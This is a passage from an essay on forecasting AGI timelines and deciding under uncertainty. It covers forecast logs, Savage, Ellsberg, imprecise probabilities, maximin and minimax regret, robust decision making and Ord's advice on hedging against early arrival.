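| An outside evaluator finds a company progressing at 2.5 times its old pace | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| AI completes 80% of the hour-long tasks that a company's staff give it | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |

A forecaster who fills in the last column commits to moving the date later if nothing dramatic happens. Kokotajlo's revenue test could also move his forecast earlier or later, but he didn't say by how much. The leading AI company's revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, fast enough to quadruple within a year.

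Some predictions need a date on which everyone can agree they failed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes July 2027 for Anthropic's prediction, which will have been wrong if AI obviously can't automate all or nearly all AI research by then. Redwood Research warns that outsiders may have to wait longer to judge the prediction if AI companies don't release their best models promptly.

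Forecasters also need a replacement for each indicator in case it stops being measured. In December 2025, Kokotajlo feared that METR would practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to build and test.

The forecaster should keep a dated log. Each entry should give the exact milestone, the same set of statistics, any conditions such as "no deliberate slowdown", and the evidence for the change. After about ten entries, the forecaster can check whether revisions tend to go in the same direction as the one before.

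To separate the effects of new data from those of a new model, the forecaster can run both models on both sets of data. For example:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2031 | 2030 |
| New model | 2034 | 2032 |

The published median moves from 2031 to 2032 because the model changed. The new data made the date earlier under both models, by one year with the old model and two with the new one. Because the later median could be mistaken for a response to disappointing progress, the log should record "one year earlier because of data, then two years later because of the new model". It should also record the order of the two steps, since reversing them would give three years later and then two years earlier.

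## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

A forecaster can revise an estimate carefully for years and still not know how far to trust it. For example, the earlier estimate of the probability that a fast takeoff starts by 2030 ranged from 14% to 34%. Governments, companies and charities have to make plans anyway. Some theorists think these planners should still settle on one probability, while others think an invented number is worse than none.

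### Savage's argument for numbers

In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had probabilities, which bets can reveal. Suppose Maria can choose between a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040 and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the AGI bet when the urn has 40 red balls, and the urn bet when it has 70. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets when there are 55 red balls, her probability for AGI by 2040 is 55%.

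Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet seven conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits those preferences. The person then acts as if maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally.

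The most important condition comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without waiting for the result. More generally, if two options give the same outcome in some situation, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them.

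A more practical reason for forecasters to use numbers is that nobody can score vague words. Someone who says there is "a serious chance" of AGI by 2030 might mean 20% or 80%. If AGI arrives by then, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and an 80% forecast gets 0.04, where lower is better. A forecaster who never gave a number can claim to have meant 80%. Vague words also leave out information. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord accepts that "no idea when it will happen" summarizes a broad distribution better than "4 years", but says it understates how much information the distribution contains.

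But a score means little until a forecaster has made many forecasts, and AGI will arrive only once. The scoring argument is therefore a good reason to put numbers on questions that will resolve soon, but a weaker one for basing a policy on a single number for AGI. Savage's proof doesn't help anyone choose that number either, because someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 5% chance and someone who gives it 95% can both meet all seven conditions.

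### Ellsberg's urn

Savage meant his conditions as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking about them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people don't want to follow them. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
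|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities fit both. Bets 3 and 4 only add the same prize for yellow to bets 1 and 2, so by Savage's principle anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4. Ellsberg tried such choices on leading economists and statisticians. Some of them, including Savage, violated the principle and stood by their choices.

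Ellsberg thought that people in this position act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a best guess and to the worst case. For bet 2, the best guess is a 1/3 chance of winning and the worst case is zero, so the person treats it as a 1/6 chance and prefers bet 1. The person treats bet 3 as a 1/2 chance and prefers bet 4, so the same rule explains both choices, which had looked inconsistent.

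Defenders of Savage have other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes one by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people apply a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet usually has some advantage. Someone who suspects a rigged urn has good reason to avoid bets 2 and 3. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people avoid the vague bet when they compare it with a clear one, but this aversion seems to disappear when they evaluate only one of the two. If people dislike vague odds only when they can compare them with clear ones, that dislike is hard to treat as a considered judgment about uncertainty. These explanations show why many people choose as they do, but they are a poor answer to someone who understands the rule, trusts the experimenter and still prefers known odds.

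### Kay and King's objection

In *Embrace radical uncertainty*, Kay describes a debate between 1920 and 1950 that set Knight and Keynes against Savage and the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Keynes briefly accepted Ramsey's case for subjective probabilities, but Kay says Keynes's experience of policy and his new economic ideas led him back to his earlier view. Most economists sided with Ramsey and Savage.

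Kay and King think this was a mistake. Their example is COVID-19. People knew pandemics were likely, but Kay and King argue that nobody knew enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. They say attaching subjective probabilities to all possible events leads to "spurious precision". It can also make uncertainty look like something a company can price and sell, the way it sells soap powder. When asked for a prediction, Kay would often rather say "I don't know".

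R-bloggers' *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* (2026) considers what people should do when, as often happens, they can't build a very good probability model. "I don't know" is an honest answer, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend money. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if a certain AI disaster happened. A minister who turns it down, and has no better use for the money, has acted as if the chance were below 5%. Leaving that number unstated makes the minister's judgment harder for others to criticize.

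A forecaster who doubts a probability can also still state one. Bayesian statisticians routinely assign probabilities to probabilities, according to R-bloggers. The earlier example did this with hazard rates of 2% and 20%, which gave a 41% chance of no AGI after 13 years.

Kay and King are still right that the 41% looks as reliable as an insurance company's figure, although it came from two invented rates with invented weights. A forecaster should therefore say where each number came from. Their COVID example supports a narrower conclusion, that broad events can be forecast more reliably than detailed ones. Before 2019, someone could have used the dates of past pandemics to estimate the chance of another within ten years, but the record gave no basis for predicting the city and month in which it would start.

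### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a person with poor evidence should hold a range of probabilities. Elga (2010) disagrees in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of why the idea is attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Putting the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 54% seems arbitrary, and no amount of computing power would help. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

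The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a state of mind as a committee of imaginary forecasters. Each member holds precise probabilities that the evidence allows and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose Maria's committee ranges from 10% to 80% on AGI by 2040, and she sees a result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. The range becomes 25% to 92%. If all the members favor the same plan, she can adopt it without deciding which of them is right.

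When the committee members disagree, the theory may leave the choice open, and Elga uses two bets on rain, offered one straight after the other, to show how this can go wrong. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, since A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But a committee whose estimates range from 10% to 80% disagrees about each bet. If Maria may refuse any bet that divides the committee, she can turn down A and then B, and miss out on a certain $5. A ministry could make the same mistake by rejecting preparations for early AGI one year and for late AGI the next, each time because the experts disagreed.

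One fix is to bet according to the middle of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because someone with a range of 10% to 80% would have to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as a 45% probability. A better reply is to consider both bets together. Chandler argues that at least one version of the theory satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's requirement, and Elga later acknowledged that a certain kind of rule forbids refusing both bets. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of rule has odd consequences in other cases. The philosopher Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities, reached "largely negative" conclusions about deciding with them, because such decisions are inevitably difficult.

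Ranges can also make evidence seem worthless. Suppose a friend writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its opposite on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and hides the marks that show which side is heads. Maria knows nothing about the statement, so her committee ranges from 10% to 90% on whether it is true. Before the toss, every member gives heads a 50% chance. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the statement is true. The committee now ranges from 10% to 90% on heads, and it would have done the same if the opposite had landed up. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

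Dilation can make avoiding free information look sensible. Suppose a bet wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Before Maria looks, every member values it at 50 cents. After she looks, the most pessimistic member expects to lose $1.50, whichever side is up. If Maria bets only when all the members approve, she will take the bet if she doesn't look and refuse it if she does. This conflicts with the principle that anyone who can see relevant evidence for free before a final decision should look first. Pedersen and Wheeler trace that principle to the statistician I. J. Good in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*.

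In reply, defenders point out that each member has learned something. A member who raises the chance of heads when the statement lands up would have lowered it if the opposite had landed up. Only the ends of the range stay the same. The trouble in the betting example comes largely from requiring unanimity. In AI forecasting, a wider range can be the right response to news. For example, METR's report on Anthropic gave people who disagreed about the cause of what it described good reasons to move their dates by very different amounts.

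No evidence can narrow a probability range from 0% to 100%. Evidence shifts the probabilities within it, but others take their places, so the range stays the same. A forecaster who uses ranges therefore has to rule out the extremes before seeing any evidence, which requires some of the judgment the range was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing a plan

People can often choose well without settling on one probability, because many different probabilities lead to the same plan. Suppose a foundation can prepare for early AGI, prepare for late AGI, or split its money. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. A plan's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same future.

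| Plan | Payoff if progress is fast | Payoff if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 80 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Mixed plan | 60 | 75 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

If the foundation has a probability of fast progress, it can compare the plans' expected values. At 40%, the mixed plan's expected value is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75, or 69, compared with 56 for the early plan and 58 for the late one. The foundation should then test how far the probability can move from 40% before another plan becomes better. The mixed plan stays best between about 23% and 64%.

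If "fast" means AGI by the end of 2030, the two mixtures of models worked out earlier gave probabilities of 47% and 29%. These differ widely, but the mixed plan is better at both, so the foundation can stop arguing about the weights. If "fast" means a fast takeoff, the probability ranges from 14% to 34%, and the late plan becomes better somewhere in that range. Even at 14%, the mixed plan would be only about six points worse than the late plan.

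Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the foundation chooses the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 40, 10 and 60, so it chooses the mixed plan. Under minimax regret, it chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the mixed plan, with a largest regret of 20. Savage himself proposed minimax regret as a practical rule for people who are vague about their probabilities.

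The agreement between the three rules depends on the payoffs. The next table changes them one row at a time.

| Change to the original payoffs | Highest expected value | Smallest largest regret | Best worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mixed plan between 23% and 64% | Mixed (20) | Mixed (60) |
| Splitting the money leaves both halves unfinished, so the mixed plan pays 45 and 60 | Late plan below 42%, early plan above; mixed plan never | Mixed (35) | Mixed (45) |
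| Early preparation prevents a catastrophe, so it pays 400 if progress is fast | Late plan below 11%, early plan above | Early (50) | Mixed (60) |
| Late preparation builds a whole new field, so it pays 300 if progress is slow | Late plan below 79%, early plan above | Late (70) | Mixed (60) |

In the second row, both rules that don't use probabilities favor a plan that isn't best at any probability. In the third, maximin still favors the mixed plan, though early preparation would achieve more than six times as much if progress were fast. Maximin makes sense for someone who can't survive a bad result, but otherwise it ignores too much of what a plan could achieve.

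Minimax regret has a stranger fault, which is that adding a plan nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone suggests a fourth plan, which pays 5 if progress is fast and 150 if it is slow. This raises the regret of every other plan if progress is slow. The largest regrets become 110 for the early plan, 70 for the late plan, 75 for the mixed plan and 75 for the new one. The foundation would switch from the mixed plan to the late plan, even though it rejects the new one. Someone who wanted the late plan chosen could suggest the fourth plan for that purpose.

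Expected value with a sensitivity test seems the best of the three for most decisions. It shows which disagreements matter, and it is hard to manipulate by adding irrelevant options. But the payoffs are guesses too, and as the table shows, they can matter more than the probability.

### Finding out where a plan fails

Real planners face far more than two possible futures. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission, and another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. Lempert, Popper and Bankes point out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that nobody in 1893 could have known which commentators to believe.

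Their method, robust decision making, is for when people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or which outcomes they want. Analysts simulate hundreds to millions of futures and look for those in which a plan does much worse than an alternative. They change the plan to deal with these failures, then test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

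Lempert and his colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century.

| Plan | Where it failed | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by one percentage point a year | Many futures, when judged by the environment or by conditions in poorer countries | Set a ten-year target and adjust policy every year to meet it |
| Allow no increase in emissions intensity by 2010 | Futures in which meeting the target cost too much | Relax the target if costs exceed 1% of GDP |
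| "Safety Valve", the same target with the cost limit | A few futures, including one in which unchecked pollution led to waves of epidemics | None |

The last plan did badly in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Nobody could say how probable those 51 were, so the analysts asked how likely they would have to be before another plan became better. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 together a probability of a bit under a fifth. People who disagree about whether the true figure is 1% or 10% can still agree on the plan.

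Robust decision making applies a sensitivity test to a whole group of futures and lets people postpone arguing about probabilities until they know which ones matter. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the computation is meant to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

The method is only as good as the list of futures. The 51 futures are about 2% of the simulations, but that doesn't give them a 2% probability, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. Lempert and colleagues consider too narrow a range of futures the greatest danger, and they asked a group of experts to invent surprises that might defeat the plan. A simulation can also include futures that make little sense, such as the one with the epidemics, in which leaders of poorer countries cared nothing about human health.

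These problems would be worse for AI, since nobody has a tested model of an economy with AGI in it, and a million simulated futures might all share the same wrong assumption. A foundation can still use the method with pen and paper. It can ask a critic to describe futures in which its plan fails, change the plan, and then ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing something else.

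### Hedging against early arrival

Ord's advice on AI is close to the mixed plan. His Forethought essay warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty about the date. One is to hear that experts disagree and believe the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AI is already changing the world and only crude responses are possible.

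He wants governments and academics to put more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He thinks they undervalue work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as starting a research field or an organization. For example, Giving What We Can, the charity he helped found in 2009, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. His advice is about the whole community's mix of projects, so one person can still work entirely on early arrival while another starts a PhD.

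Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. At the end of 2026, one in five may now be too low, since several forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher could well arrive in 2027. The next table shows how the case for a five-year project depends on this probability.

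| Chance that transformative AI arrives first | Share of the project's value that remains | How many times better than the best quick project it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. If so, many slow projects are still worthwhile at 50%, but few are at 90%. Work on AI safety is also more valuable now, while few people do it, so a slow project has to be even better to be worth choosing.

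The evidence of late 2026 seems strong enough to raise Ord's 20% considerably, but not to 90%. This is because AI that replaces AI researchers would still have to transform the rest of the world before it made a book on the subject useless. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events not happen in 2027.

People can also redesign slow projects to produce some value early. Suppose a finished book would be worth 100. The author could instead publish the main chapters as essays within a year, worth 30, and later finish a slightly worse book, worth another 60. If there is a 20% chance that the book comes too late, the original plan has an expected value of 80 and the new one 78. If the chance is 60%, the expected values are 40 and 54. The redesign therefore loses little if Ord's figure is right and helps a great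 deal if that figure is much too low.

Evidence of faster progress can also weaken the case for early preparation, because faster progress would leave less time for that work too. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Suppose fast progress would reduce what early preparation achieves in the foundation's original table from 80 to 30, and what the mixed plan achieves from 60 to 25. The mixed plan is then best only if the chance of fast progress is between 50% and about 88%, and below 50% the foundation should prepare for late arrival. The foundation would have to estimate both when superintelligence will arrive and what its early work could still achieve. Work that could delay superintelligence might then be the best early preparation, since a delay would also give the slower projects time to produce results.
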